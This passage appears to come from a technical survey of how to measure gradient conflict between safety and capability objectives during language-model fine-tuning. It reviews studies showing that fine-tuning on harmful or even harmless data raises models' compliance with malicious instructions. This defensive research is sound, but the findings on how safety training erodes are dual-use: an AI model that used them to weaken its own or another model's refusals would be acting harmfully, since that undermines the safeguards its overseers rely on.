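The plain cosine describes a step along the gradient itself. Adam's rescaling can turn the step in quite a different direction. Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, give the resulting first-order change in one objective's loss. For the safety loss it is

$$\Delta L_s\approx-\eta\,g_s^\top D^{-1}\hat m,$$

where $\hat m$ is Adam's running average of past gradients, as before, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its scales, $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$. The relevant quantity is the inner product of the safety gradient with the rescaled step.

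Adam's rescaling can reverse the sign of the cosine. For example, a safety gradient of $(1,1)$ and a capability gradient of $(-10,1)$ have an inner product of $-9$ and a cosine of $-0.63$, which is a strong conflict. Most of that conflict is in the first parameter. If Adam's running average equals the current capability gradient, and Adam divides its two components by $20$ and $1$, the step is based on $(-0.5,1)$. The inner product with the safety gradient is then $+0.5$, so the capability step lowers the safety loss.

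The inner product can also change from positive to negative, which is harmful. In an example from *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026), one loss has gradient $(1,1)$ and the proposed direction is $(1,-0.5)$, so their inner product is $+0.5$. Multiplying the direction's entries by 0.1 and 10 gives $(0.1,-5)$, and the inner product becomes $-4.9$.

Momentum, the running average in $\hat m$, can cause a mismatch even without rescaling. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) notes that with Adam's usual setting, each new gradient makes up only 10% of the average. The step may therefore still follow a direction that no longer suits the current gradients. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* measured how often this happens in networks that solve physics equations, which train on two or three losses. A projection method first produced a direction that conflicted with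 none of the losses. On three equations, plain gradient descent always kept the step free of conflict. With momentum, the step conflicted with at least one loss in 51% to 86% of cases, and with Adam in 13% to 65%. These networks are very different from language models, so the percentages may not carry over, but the mechanism is the same.

To measure the adjusted product, a researcher needs the optimizer's running averages as well as the model's parameters, but developers of open models often publish only the parameters. The researcher can approximate the averages by running the optimizer's averaging over many batches without updating the parameters, although the result won't exactly match the original history. The averages should come from different batches from the measurement, so that the same noise doesn't affect both.

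We can also compute an adjusted cosine by dividing each entry of both gradients by the square root of its scale, then taking the ordinary cosine. This gives 0.20 for the example above. The inner product is still $+0.5$, and the random projection and noise correction work as before. The adjusted cosine leaves out momentum, so it describes the two current gradients rather than the full step. The noise scale also has to be measured on the rescaled gradients. McCandlish and colleagues tried a similar rescaling when using the noise scale to predict useful batch sizes, with mixed results.

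### When a combined step raises the safety loss

In combined training, the safety gradient offsets some of the damage from the capability gradient. The formula that *CORD* gives for the change in one loss under plain gradient descent applies to the safety loss too. With the safety weight $w$ written out, it becomes

$$\Delta L_s\approx-\eta\left(g_s\cdot g_c+w\|g_s\|^2\right).$$

The safety loss rises when the expression in brackets is negative. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the condition

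$$\cos(g_s,g_c)<-\frac{w\|g_s\|}{\|g_c\|}.$$

Suppose the safety weight is 0.1, the safety gradient has length 2 and the capability gradient has length 8. The threshold is then $-0.025$, so even a slight conflict raises the safety loss. With a weight of 1 and lengths of 5 and 4, the threshold is $-1.25$. No cosine can be that low, so a small enough step lowers the safety loss however strongly the gradients conflict. With small enough steps, a cosine of $-0.2$ would therefore raise the safety loss in the first run but not in the second.

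Rescaling the safety loss changes this threshold but not the cosine. Doubling the safety weight $w$ doubles the threshold's magnitude, so the gradients can conflict more before the safety loss rises. It also halves the magnitude of the corresponding threshold for capability, whose loss rises when the cosine is below $-\|g_c\|/(w\|g_s\|)$. The two thresholds multiply to 1, so they can't both lie between $-1$ and 0, and a small combined step cannot raise both losses.

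Noise can make a harmful conflict look safe by this test. Suppose the true cosine is $-0.3$, the gradients have equal length and the safety weight is 0.1. The threshold is then $-0.1$, so the average step raises the safety loss, but the raw cosine of $-0.033$ from the earlier example is above the threshold. Noise also inflates the measured lengths, so they need correcting too. The inner product of two independent gradients for the same objective estimates the squared length without this bias.

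With Adam, the lengths and the ordinary cosine no longer determine the threshold. If momentum is ignored and the scales are fixed, the safety loss rises when

$$g_s^\top D^{-1}g_c<-w\,g_s^\top D^{-1}g_s.$$

In the example with scales of $(20,1)$, the left side is $+0.5$ and the right side is $-1.05w$, so a small combined step lowers the safety loss at any positive weight $w$. Under plain gradient descent, a small combined step with the same two gradients would raise the safety loss at any weight below 4.5.

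## Other measures of gradient conflict

The cosine ignores the lengths of the two gradients, which partly determine whether a combined step raises the safety loss. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that the cosine can therefore overstate the importance of very small gradients, and that it is undefined when a gradient is zero. Other measures include the lengths, compare gradients parameter by parameter, or use no gradients. Most of the examples below reuse the earlier conflicting pair, a capability gradient of $(4,3)$ and a safety gradient of $(-4,3)$, both of length 5, with a cosine of $-0.28$.

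Some measures leave out gradient length deliberately. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) scores conflict separately in each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. Gradient sizes vary a lot across layers, so the paper uses $(1-\cos)/2$ for conflict and a separate term for how sensitive the model is to each head. The conflict score runs from 0 to 1. Perpendicular gradients, which don't conflict, score 0.5, and the example pair scores 0.64.

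### Unequal lengths

Yu and colleagues compare the lengths with the gradient magnitude similarity,

$$\Phi=\frac{2\,\|g_s\|\,\|g_c\|}{\|g_s\|^2+\|g_c\|^2}.$$

Gradient magnitude similarity equals 1 when the two gradients have equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. The example pair has a similarity of 1. If the safety gradient were ten times longer, the cosine would still be $-0.28$, but the similarity would fall to 0.20 and the safety gradient would largely determine the combined step.

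Gradient magnitude similarity needs only the lengths of the two gradients, which are already computed for the cosine. The safety gradient should include its loss weight, because the weight affects which objective dominates. The similarity doesn't show which gradient is longer, so it is worth recording both lengths as well. Batch noise can also hide a large difference in length. If the true lengths are 1 and 10 and noise adds 100 to each squared length, the measured similarity is 0.94 instead of 0.20.

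### Curvature along the step

A step can also do more damage than the gradients predict because the loss curves. For the combined loss $L$ with gradient $g$, Yu and colleagues define the multi-task curvature between the current parameters $\theta$ and the next ones $\theta'$ as

$$H=\int_0^1 g^\top\,\nabla^2L\big(\theta+a(\theta'-\theta)\big)\,g\;da,$$

where $\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This is the average curvature along the path, multiplied by the squared length of the gradient. The example pair has a combined gradient of $(0,6)$. If the combined loss has a constant curvature of 12 along the second parameter, $H$ is $36\cdot12=432$.

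Computing second derivatives for a large model is expensive, so in their experiments Yu and colleagues estimate the curvature from the loss before and after a step $\delta$:

$$2\left[L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)-g\cdot\delta\right].$$

The training program already has the old loss and the gradient, so the estimate needs only one more evaluation of the loss, on the same batch. The result scales with the square of the step length, so in the example it is 0.0432 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 4.32 at 0.1. Dividing by $\|\delta\|^2$ gives the curvature, 12, in both cases, and also works for Adam's steps. The bracket is usually tiny compared with the loss, so 16-bit rounding error can exceed it.

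The curvature of the combined loss is the sum of contributions from both objectives, so a total of 12 could be 10 from safety and 2 from capability, or the reverse. Using the safety loss and the safety gradient in the same formula isolates the safety part but requires another evaluation.

### When conflict, unequal lengths and curvature coincide

Yu and colleagues call the harmful combination described earlier, of conflict, very unequal gradients and high curvature, the "tragic triad". They support their claim about it with a theorem that compares one ordinary step with one step of their projection method. The projected step gives a combined loss at least as low if three conditions hold:

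$$\cos\le-\Phi,\qquad \ell\ge\xi M,\qquad \eta\ge\frac{2}{\ell-\xi M}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest curvature of the combined loss, $\ell$ is a lower bound on its average curvature along the ordinary step, and

$$\xi=(1-\cos^2)\,\frac{\|g_s-g_c\|^2}{\|g_s+g_c\|^2}.$$

The first condition requires stronger conflict when the lengths are more similar, and the example pair fails it because its gradients have equal lengths, which gives a similarity of 1. Gradients with lengths 1 and 10 and a cosine of $-0.6$ satisfy it easily. Their $\xi$ is about 0.81, so the curvature along the step must be at least 81% of the maximum.

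The theorem is much weaker than it first appears because it requires a large learning rate. In this example, the rate must be at least $10.7/M$, more than five times the stability limit of $2/M$. In general, it must be at least $2/\ell$, and at such rates the ordinary step fails to lower the combined loss. The theorem therefore shows only that projection is no worse than a step that overshoots. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the triad could still matter at normal learning rates, but showing this would require other evidence.

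### The normalised inner product

Li and colleagues combine direction and length in one number,

$$r=\frac{g_s\cdot g_c}{\|g_s\|^2+\|g_c\|^2},$$

which equals half the cosine times the magnitude similarity and lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For the example pair it is $-7/50=-0.14$.

In terms of $r$, the earlier first-order formula for the fall in the combined loss becomes

$$\eta\left(\|g_s\|^2+\|g_c\|^2\right)(1+2r),$$

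so a value of $-0.14$ means that conflict removes 28% of the progress that perpendicular gradients of the same lengths would make. The cosine gives this percentage only when the lengths are equal. The calculation needs no numbers beyond those in the cosine.

The normalised inner product can be close to zero even when a combined step raises the loss of the objective with the smaller gradient. Suppose the capability gradient grows to $(40,30)$ and the safety gradient stays at $(-4,3)$. Then $r$ is only $-0.028$, and conflict reduces progress on the combined loss by less than 6%. But a combined step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the safety loss by about 0.45, to first order. Li and colleagues' basic definition of conflict would detect this because it uses the inner product of one objective's gradient with the gradient of the combined loss. For safety, that inner product is $-45$ here.

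### Disagreement parameter by parameter

Two gradients can point in similar directions overall and still disagree about most of the parameters. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures sign disagreement as the share of parameters for which at least two gradients have opposite signs. For two gradients with $N$ entries each, this is

$$\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[g_s^{(p)}g_c^{(p)}<0\right],$$

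where the bracket counts 1 when the signs differ and 0 otherwise. The gradients $(10,1,1,1)$ and $(10,-1,-1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.94 but disagree on 75% of the parameters. Sadrieh found a similar pattern when comparing gradients for different wordings of the same prompt, with clearly positive cosines alongside widespread sign conflict.

Sign disagreement between gradients matters more with Adam than with plain gradient descent, because Adam's rescaling makes the steps for different parameters more equal in size. But counting the parameters whose signs disagree gives a disagreement between 0.0001 and $-0.0001$ the same weight as one between 10 and $-10$, and most small entries are largely noise. If an entry's true value is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, its measured sign is wrong 46% of the time, so two batches of the same safety data would disagree on about half of such parameters.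 The disagreement expected by chance also rises with the number of gradients. If the signs are random, the expected fraction of parameters on which $T$ gradients don't all have the same sign is $1-2^{1-T}$, which is 50% for two gradients and 94% for five.

Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, take size into account with a measure called sign purity. For one parameter, or any other number that several losses try to change, it is

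$$\mathcal P=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i|g_i|}\right).$$

A purity of 0 or 1 means full agreement, and 0.5 means that the gradients cancel exactly. Gradients of 3 and 1 give a purity of 1, and gradients of 7 and $-3$ give 0.7. In the example pair, the first parameter has a purity of 0.5 and the second a purity of 1.

Both measures need the uncompressed gradients, because random projection mixes the parameters together. Chen and colleagues use far less memory by taking gradients with respect to activations, the intermediate values a network computes for each input, usually at a single layer. Safety and capability losses come from different inputs, so their activation gradients are not directly comparable. The method therefore multiplies each gradient by the sign of its activation and sums the results over the batch before computing the purity. It does not detect disagreement in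 layers it doesn't measure.

### Cancellation in an average

Safety data often come in several groups, such as refusals, honest answers and privacy protection, and training averages their gradients with those from capability data. Sadrieh measures how much length this averaging loses:

$$\text{cancellation}=1-\frac{\|\bar g\|}{\frac1T\sum_{l=1}^{T}\|g_l\|},$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the $T$ gradients. The average of the example pair is $(0,3)$, with length 3, so the cancellation is $1-3/5=0.4$.

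Some cancellation occurs without any conflict. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length give 0.29, and ten give 0.68, so the result needs comparing with $1-1/\sqrt T$, the value for $T$ such gradients. Noise has the same effect, because it makes gradients from separate batches closer to perpendicular. Cancellation can be low even when a long gradient overrides a short one. If two gradients have lengths 10 and 1 and point in opposite directions, averaging loses only 18% of the length, but the average points directly opposite the shorter gradient.

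Bui and colleagues use the word for the steps described earlier, in which the two halves of a batch have opposed and unusually short gradients. They count gradients as short when their average length is below the 25th percentile of a successful run. The measure therefore requires such a run for comparison, and it doesn't show how much length is lost.

An older measure, gradient diversity, divides the sum of the gradients' squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. For two gradients it equals $1/(1+2r)$, which is 1.39 for the example pair. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) notes that it is most sensitive when the cosine is strongly negative. For two gradients of equal length, it is 10 at a cosine of $-0.9$ and 100 at $-0.99$. The paper also notes that it takes less computation than comparing every pair. With 100 gradients, it needs 100 lengths and one sum instead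 of 4,950 cosines.

A cheap way to find out which member of a group causes the conflict is to compare each gradient with the average of the others. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, a method for selecting training examples, define an example's conflict as

$$\max\{0,\,-\cos(g_i,\bar g)\},$$

where $\bar g$ is the average over the examples already selected. It matters that $\bar g$ leaves out the example under test. If two mathematics problems have gradient $(4,3)$ and a refusal has $(-4,3)$, the refusal's conflict with the mathematics problems is 0.28. Including the refusal in the average would reduce its conflict to zero.

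### How many directions a group contains

Groups of gradients with different structures can have the same average pairwise cosine. Suppose six kinds of safety data have an average of 0.4. They could form two families of three, with identical gradients within each family and perpendicular gradients between them, so that two directions cover all six. Alternatively, every pair could have a cosine of 0.4, in which case each kind of data adds a direction that the others don't cover.

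The effective rank distinguishes these cases. Sadrieh puts the cosines of all pairs in a matrix, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_T$, which measure how much of the group lies along each of $T$ perpendicular directions, and divides them by their sum to get shares $p_1,\dots,p_T$. The effective rank is then

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\log p_i\right).$$

It is 2.0 for the two families and about 4.5 when every pair has a cosine of 0.4.

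The effective rank is a poor measure of conflict by itself. For two gradients, it is 1.92 whether their cosine is $-0.28$ or $+0.28$, and 1 whether they are identical or exactly opposite. It is useful for deciding how many safety gradients to track separately, but the signs of the cosines still have to be read from the matrix.

Storing six gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 192 gigabytes. Sadrieh's program splits the gradients by parameter across processors, so with eight processors each would hold 24 gigabytes. Cancellation and effective rank depend only on the gradients' lengths and inner products, so for these two measures random projection reduces the storage much further.

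### Shared directions within a layer

Most of a language model's parameters belong to weight matrices, each of which turns a list of input features into a list of output features. The gradient for such a matrix is a matrix of the same shape. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts,

$$G=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $u_i$ is a direction among the output features, $v_i$ is a direction among the input features, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that part. Zhang and colleagues use the cumulative explained ratio to see how far a gradient is concentrated in its $k$ strongest parts:

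$$\text{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

With singular values 3, 1 and 1, the strongest part accounts for $9/11$, or 82%. Comparing this ratio between objectives requires batches with similar numbers of tokens, because a weight matrix's gradient can't contain more parts than the batch has tokens. For a batch of 40 tokens, the ratio always reaches 100% by $k=40$.

The $k$ strongest directions span a subspace, and researchers can compare the safety and capability subspaces directly. If the columns of $Q_s$ and $Q_c$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, the overlap is

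$$\phi=\frac{\|Q_s^\top Q_c\|_F^2}{\min(k_s,k_c)},$$

where $k_s$ and $k_c$ are the numbers of directions and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, a value of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

Subspace overlap can reveal a shared feature when the cosine is zero. Take the gradients

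$$G_s=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_c=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two matrices have no nonzero entries in the same place, so their cosine is zero. But both change only the first output feature, so their output directions have an overlap of 1. Their input directions are perpendicular, so those have an overlap of 0. The result can therefore depend on whether input or output directions are compared. Zhang and colleagues use output directions, while *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses the $v_i$.

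That paper also reports the principal angles between the subspaces, whose cosines are the singular values of $Q_s^\top Q_c$. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines, so different sets of angles can give the same overlap. For example, two planes have an overlap of 0.5 if they share one direction exactly and are perpendicular in the other, or if they differ by 45 degrees in both. In the first case, protecting the shared direction might be enough.

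The overlap has no sign, because reversing a gradient leaves its subspace unchanged. It is 1 for identical gradients and for exactly opposite ones. A high value shows where the objectives could interact, but only the inner product shows whether they help or harm each other there. The overlap also grows with the number of directions. Two random subspaces of $k$ directions among 4,096 features have an expected overlap of $k/4096$, which is 0.002 for 10 directions and 0.24 for 1,000.

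Fully decomposing every large matrix is slow, but programs can extract just the strongest directions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a step of their method takes on the order of $(B+k)N$ operations, compared with $BN$ for ordinary fine-tuning, where $B$ is the batch size, $k$ the number of directions, and $N$ the number of parameters. With a batch of 64 and 10 directions, the method adds about a sixth to the computation.

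### Weighting an update by its effect on safe responses

A direction can matter for safety even when the safety gradient along it is zero. As with the divergence from the safe model, the gradient vanishes at the minimum and leaves the cosine undefined, but moving away still does damage, and more so in sharply curved directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply the same quadratic approximation to a complete change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta$:

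$$\Delta L_s\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta .$$

The curvature matrix $F$, called the Fisher matrix, describes how strongly movement in each direction changes the model's probabilities for its responses. The approximation assumes that the original model is already optimal on the safety data.

The full matrix would have a row and a column for every parameter, so Springer and colleagues treat each weight matrix separately. They compute gradients on 100 safe responses and use a random projection to compress each one to 4,096 numbers. They build a small Fisher matrix from the results and compress the fine-tuning update in the same way. With $d$ for the compressed update and $h_i$ for the compressed gradient of the log-probability of safe response $i$, their Overlap Score is

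$$\text{OS}=d^\top F d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i\cdot d)^2,$$

if $F$ averages over the $n$ responses. Suppose two safe responses have gradients $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$. An update of $(0.1,0)$ scores $(0.09+0.01)/2=0.05$, while an equally long update of $(0,0.1)$ scores 0.02.

The score works where the cosine fails because it squares each inner product before averaging. If the two gradients were $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, they would average to zero, leaving no safety gradient to compare with. The first update would still score 0.09, because it changes the probability of both responses.

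The squaring also removes the sign, so an update that makes the model safer can score as high as one that makes it more harmful. It turns compression errors into an upward bias, so an update perpendicular to every gradient still gets a small positive score. With only 100 responses, the uncompressed score would be zero for any update perpendicular to all their gradients, even one that damaged safety on other requests. Doubling an update quadruples its score, so a comparison of directions should first divide the score by the squared length of the update.

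The score initially requires 100 gradient computations, but the resulting Fisher matrices can be reused for every model fine-tuned from the same starting point. The score uses the finished update, so it can flag a model before any safety test but not before training. It also relies on the original model's Fisher matrices, but Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions change during training, and that curvature can move the model towards them even if the first steps avoid them. They also report that the score tracked harmfulness less clearly for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

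### Reward covariance in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the rewards themselves show which objectives a step favours. The update rule of Lu and Jiang, used earlier in the refusal example, multiplies the probability of an answer $y$ by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ before rescaling, where $s(y)$ is the combined score. For a small step size $\eta$, the new probability is approximately

$$p(y)\left[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\right],$$

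where $\bar s$ is the average combined score. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Multiplying by an objective's reward $r_m(y)$ and adding up over all the answers gives the change in that objective's average reward:

$$\Delta r_m\approx\eta\sum_y p(y)\,r_m(y)\,(s(y)-\bar s)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s).$$

Under Lu and Jiang's covariance law, a small step improves an objective if answers with a higher combined score also tend to earn more of that objective's reward. With several prompts, the law uses the covariance within each prompt, averaged over the prompts.

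Their two-response example makes this concrete. One answer is good for a chosen objective and the other is bad for it. If the bad answer has probability $p$, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})\,(s_{\text{good}}-s_{\text{bad}}).$$

In the earlier example of a refusal and a harmful answer, the safety rewards were 1 and 0, the combined scores were 1 and 2, and the harmful answer had a probability of 10%. The covariance for safety is therefore $0.1\cdot0.9\cdot1\cdot(-1)=-0.09$. At a step size of 0.1, the law predicts that the average safety reward will fall by 0.0090, and the exact fall is 0.0094. At a step size of 1, the predicted fall is 0.09 and the exact fall is 0.13.

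When the combined score is a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits into one term per reward. In this example, the safety reward has a covariance of 0.09 with itself and $-0.18$ with the helpfulness reward. With a safety weight of $w$ and a helpfulness weight of 1, the total is $0.09w-0.18$, so safety improves only if $w$ is above 2.

None of this requires separate gradients, because the update rule determines the new probabilities from the scores. The training program already samples several answers to each prompt and records their rewards, so calculating the covariance takes almost no extra computation. Suppose four answers to a harmful request have safety rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and combined scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2. The averages are 0.75 and 1.25, and the covariance, which is the average product of the deviations from them, is about $-0.19$.

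Methods such as GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how far one step can change an answer's probability. Lu and Jiang show that the law still holds if clipping removes little enough of the update. In practice, they replace the combined score with the weight that the clipped update gives each answer, and smooth the covariance over recent batches because the estimate from a single batch is noisy.

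The covariance for safety can change sign during training even if the rewards and weights stay fixed. Suppose a model refuses 50% of the time, gives a useful harmful answer 10% of the time and gives a useless harmful answer 40% of the time, with combined scores of 1, 2 and 0. The covariance starts at $+0.15$ because refusals mostly replace useless answers. The average safety reward rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. By then useless answers are less common, so the covariance turns negative and useful harmful answers start to displace refusals. After small steps that add up to a step size of 2, the safety reward has fallen to 0.39, a decline that a single positive measurement early in training would not have shown.

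The covariance is also zero whenever all the sampled answers to a prompt get the same safety reward, even if rare harmful answers are becoming more likely. More fundamentally, the law treats each prompt's probabilities as separately adjustable, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Training on math problems could make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests that aren't in the training batch. The covariance can't detect that kind of interference, but the inner product of the safety and capability gradients can.

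### Choosing a measure

| Setting | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One objective may dominate the combined step | Magnitude similarity, alongside the cosine | The two gradient lengths, including loss weights |
| Steps may be too long for the curvature | Curvature along the step | One more loss evaluation per objective |
| Conflict may be slowing the combined loss | Normalised inner product | The same numbers as the cosine |
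| Training uses Adam, or combines gradients parameter by parameter | Sign disagreement or sign purity | Uncompressed gradients and a baseline from repeated batches |
| Each step averages many groups of data | Cancellation | One gradient per group, which can be compressed |
| Many kinds of safety data may share a few directions | Effective rank | The cosine of every pair |
| A few examples may cause most of the conflict | Conflict with the average of the others | One gradient per example |
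| A developer wants to find shared features in a layer | Subspace overlap and principal angles | The strongest singular directions of each gradient |
| Several fine-tuned models share one safe starting model | Fisher-weighted overlap | Gradients on safe responses and the finished updates |
| Reinforcement learning gives each answer several rewards | Reward covariance | The rewards of several answers per prompt |

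## What gradient measurements on language models have found

Studies of language models have found most consistently that gradients from harmful training data oppose the safety gradient. On harmless data, the cosines are small and their sign varies between studies. Three of the five studies discussed here compared a safety gradient with a task gradient during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used mathematics problems, database queries and harmful answers as the task. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of harmful examples in the task data, and *NeuronGuard* tracked the sign of the inner product from step to step. The other two studies are less directly relevant. Giordani compared gradients on the same code under different prompts, and Li and colleagues compared sources of pretraining text.

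| Study | Model | Data compared | Safety loss | Batch size | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refusals with mathematics, SQL or harmful answers | Loss on refusals | 64 in training; not stated for the cosines | Around zero for mathematics and SQL, strongly negative for harmful answers |
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT by default | Safety data with film reviews and harmful answers | Not stated for the cosines | 10 in training | 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.16 with only harmful data |
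| *NeuronGuard* | A Llama model | Safety data with film reviews | Three terms, described below | Not stated | Negative in "a large fraction" of steps |
| Giordani | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Insecure code under two kinds of prompt | None | Single examples | Often zero or negative, after subtracting a mean |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2-style, 750 million and 1 billion parameters | Languages, or kinds of English text | None | 256 in training | Mostly positive, seldom below −0.1 |

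None of the five corrected its cosines for batch noise, which pulls them towards zero.

### Harmful data

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of a harmless task and harmful questions with harmful answers. Their default harmless task was SST2, which involves labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. As the share of harmful data grew, the cosine similarity between the task gradient and the safety gradient fell steadily.

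| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

This is better evidence than a single negative cosine, because only one factor changes. The results are also close to what mixing alone would produce. The gradient on a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the gradients on its parts, so at a fixed checkpoint its inner product with the safety gradient changes linearly with the mixture. The cosine can depart slightly from a straight line, because the length of the averaged gradient changes too. A straight line between the two ends would give −0.025, −0.07 and −0.115 for the three mixtures, and each measured value is within 0.025 of that. The measurements look like a single conflict, between harmful answers and refusals, that weakens as the share of film reviews grows.

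The sizes of these cosines are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't state which checkpoint or safety loss was used to measure them, and it gives no error ranges. If noise had shrunk all five cosines by a factor of five, the true values would range from 0.1 to −0.8.

Zhang and colleagues also found strongly negative cosines when the task data were 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The negative sign is expected, since training on such examples makes the kind of answer that refusal training discourages more probable. Five passes through the 100 examples, only about ten training steps at their batch size of 64, raised the share of malicious instructions that Llama complied with from 1.5% to 95.5%.

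### Harmless data

The papers disagree about harmless data. Yi and colleagues conclude from their cosine of 0.02 that such data do not conflict with safety. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they mostly do, though their description of the evidence is mixed. They call the cosines for mathematics and SQL mostly negative, but also write that the cosine oscillates around zero and frequently drops below it. They plot the values only for Llama and report no average, share of negative steps or noise baseline.

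These findings may be compatible. If the true cosine is 0.02 and batch noise gives individual readings a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the readings will be negative. A single overall figure would then show no conflict, even though a plot of every step would show it often.

The difference between the tasks could also matter. An SST2 answer is a one-word label, while a mathematics solution runs to several sentences, and a task that rewards long, compliant answers might work against short refusals. But the choice of SST2 can't by itself explain why Yi and colleagues found no negative inner products, because *NeuronGuard* also fine-tuned a Llama model on SST2, without harmful examples in the task data, and still found them in many steps. The phrase "a large fraction" is hard to interpret without a percentage, because two unrelated gradients would have a negative inner product in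 about half of all steps.

The safety loss is a more likely source of the difference. *NeuronGuard* is designed to protect models against attackers who switch off the neurons most responsible for refusals. Its safety loss combines the ordinary loss on refusals, the same loss with the most safety-related 5% of neurons in each layer set to zero, and a penalty on differences between the model's outputs with and without those neurons. A model that already refuses harmful requests has little to learn from the ordinary refusal loss, but it has probably never had to refuse without those neurons. The extra terms therefore train new behaviour, which may well compete with learning the task. A conflict with this loss doesn't show that the task was eroding the refusals the model already gave.

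Yi and colleagues also followed the cosine through a run with 25% harmful data and found it consistently negative. Some of this persistent conflict could come from their method's safety loss, the divergence from the original model. Early in fine-tuning, that loss opposes almost any step that changes the model's answers to harmful requests. For the same reason, the positive cosine on clean data would be surprising if they had measured it with the divergence early in training. They may have used the ordinary refusal loss or a later checkpoint for that measurement.

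The trained parameters also differed. Yi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 8, and *NeuronGuard* trained adapters of rank 32. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure the cosines between safety gradients and the gradients for film reviews, mathematics and SQL in one model, at the same checkpoints, with each of the safety losses in turn. None of the three studies did this.

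Fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe, whatever the sign of the cosine. In addition to the Llama experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Twenty passes through the mathematics data raised Mistral's compliance with malicious instructions from 23.6% to 42.0% and Qwen's from 12.1% to 31.6%. With the SQL data, compliance reached 62.4% for Mistral and 52.8% for Qwen.

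Some of the extra damage from SQL training probably comes from its longer run rather than from stronger conflict. At a batch size of 64, five passes through the 77,577 SQL examples take about 6,000 steps, while twenty passes through the 7,473 mathematics problems take about 2,300. On Llama, the SQL run ended with a compliance rate of 28.5% and the mathematics run with 14.5%. Small negative cosines can also add up over a long run. If the gradient lengths stay the same, an average cosine of −0.01 over 6,000 steps does as much first-order damage as −0.1 over 600 steps, even though individual readings at −0.01 could easily look like noise around zero.

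### How concentrated the safety gradient is

Zhang and colleagues also calculated, this time on all three models, how much of each gradient's squared length (sometimes called its energy) is in its strongest singular directions.

| Model | Directions kept | Safety (%) | Mathematics (%) | SQL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10 | 85 | 45 | 35 |
| Mistral | 10 | 88 | 48 | 32 |
| Qwen | 10 | 90 | 32 | 40 |
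| Llama | 100 | 96 | 77 | 70 |
| Mistral | 100 | 98 | 80 | 74 |
| Qwen | 100 | 98 | 75 | 82 |

The contrast is large, appears in every model, and is the most consistent result in the paper. Zhang and colleagues take it to mean that safety itself depends on a few directions, but it could also mean that refusals resemble one another. Most of them apologise, decline and add a sentence about rules or the law, so training on each one changes the model in nearly the same way.

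The concentration probably does not come from a batch with few tokens, which would also limit the number of directions. For Llama, 1,000 directions capture only 98% of the safety gradient's energy, so the batch must have contained more than 1,000 tokens. The SQL result is some evidence against the similar-wording explanation, because database queries are also formulaic but their gradients are spread out. A direct test would use harmless questions that all receive the same short, polite answer. If ten directions captured 85% of that gradient as well, the concentration would have little to do with safety.

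The paper's other structural claim is that one example is enough to find the main safety directions. In Llama, the subspace from a single refusal overlapped with the one from a full batch by more than 0.8. The significance of this overlap depends on the number of directions in each subspace, which the paper doesn't give for this comparison. If the batch's subspace had 2,000 of 4,096 possible directions, a random small subspace would overlap with it by 0.49.

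Better support comes from tests that varied the examples used in the projection method described below. One general question about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal, protected the model about as well as a batch of 64 varied examples. Examples about one specific kind of harm protected well against that kind but not always against others.

A single example is a weak measure of conflict, though. The sign of the inner product shows only whether a step would make the model less likely to give that one refusal in those words. Because the method uses the same example at every step, any peculiarity in its wording affects the whole run instead of averaging out.

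### Removing the conflict

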